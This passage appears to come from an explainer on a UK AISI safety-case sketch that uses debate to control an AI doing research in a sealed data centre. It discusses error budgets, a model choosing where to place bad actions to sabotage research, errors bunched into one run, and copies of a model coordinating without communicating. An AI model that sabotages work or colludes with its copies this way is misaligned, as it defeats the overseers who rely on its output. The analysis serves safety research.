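| 4 | how many errors to expect in one run | how many bad actions serious harm would take |

Premise 2 also requires the arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors don't change the conclusion. The sketch hasn't filled in the evidence for this. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol the team had in mind, now has a proof for stable arguments, but training would still have to find a good estimator.

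Premise 4 restricts the argument to uses where single failures are tolerable. In the sketch, the AI works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. The company uses the paper only if it passes several further debates.

If a run involves 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, about ten actions are bad. That may be tolerable if sabotaging the research takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes one. A capable model might also choose where to fail rather than fail at random, so the sketch assumes every error has the worst possible effect.

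An average error rate isn't enough either. A model that makes 50 errors in one run and none in the next four still averages ten per run. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs, but UK AISI notes that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. The same worry was one reason Christiano's scheme for questioning a hostile prover failed.

UK AISI itself says the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques". It expects good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

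Premise 4 fails when one mistake could be catastrophic, and retraining after the mistake comes too late. For such cases, the team tentatively suggests having the model propose many actions and checking them before it carries one out.
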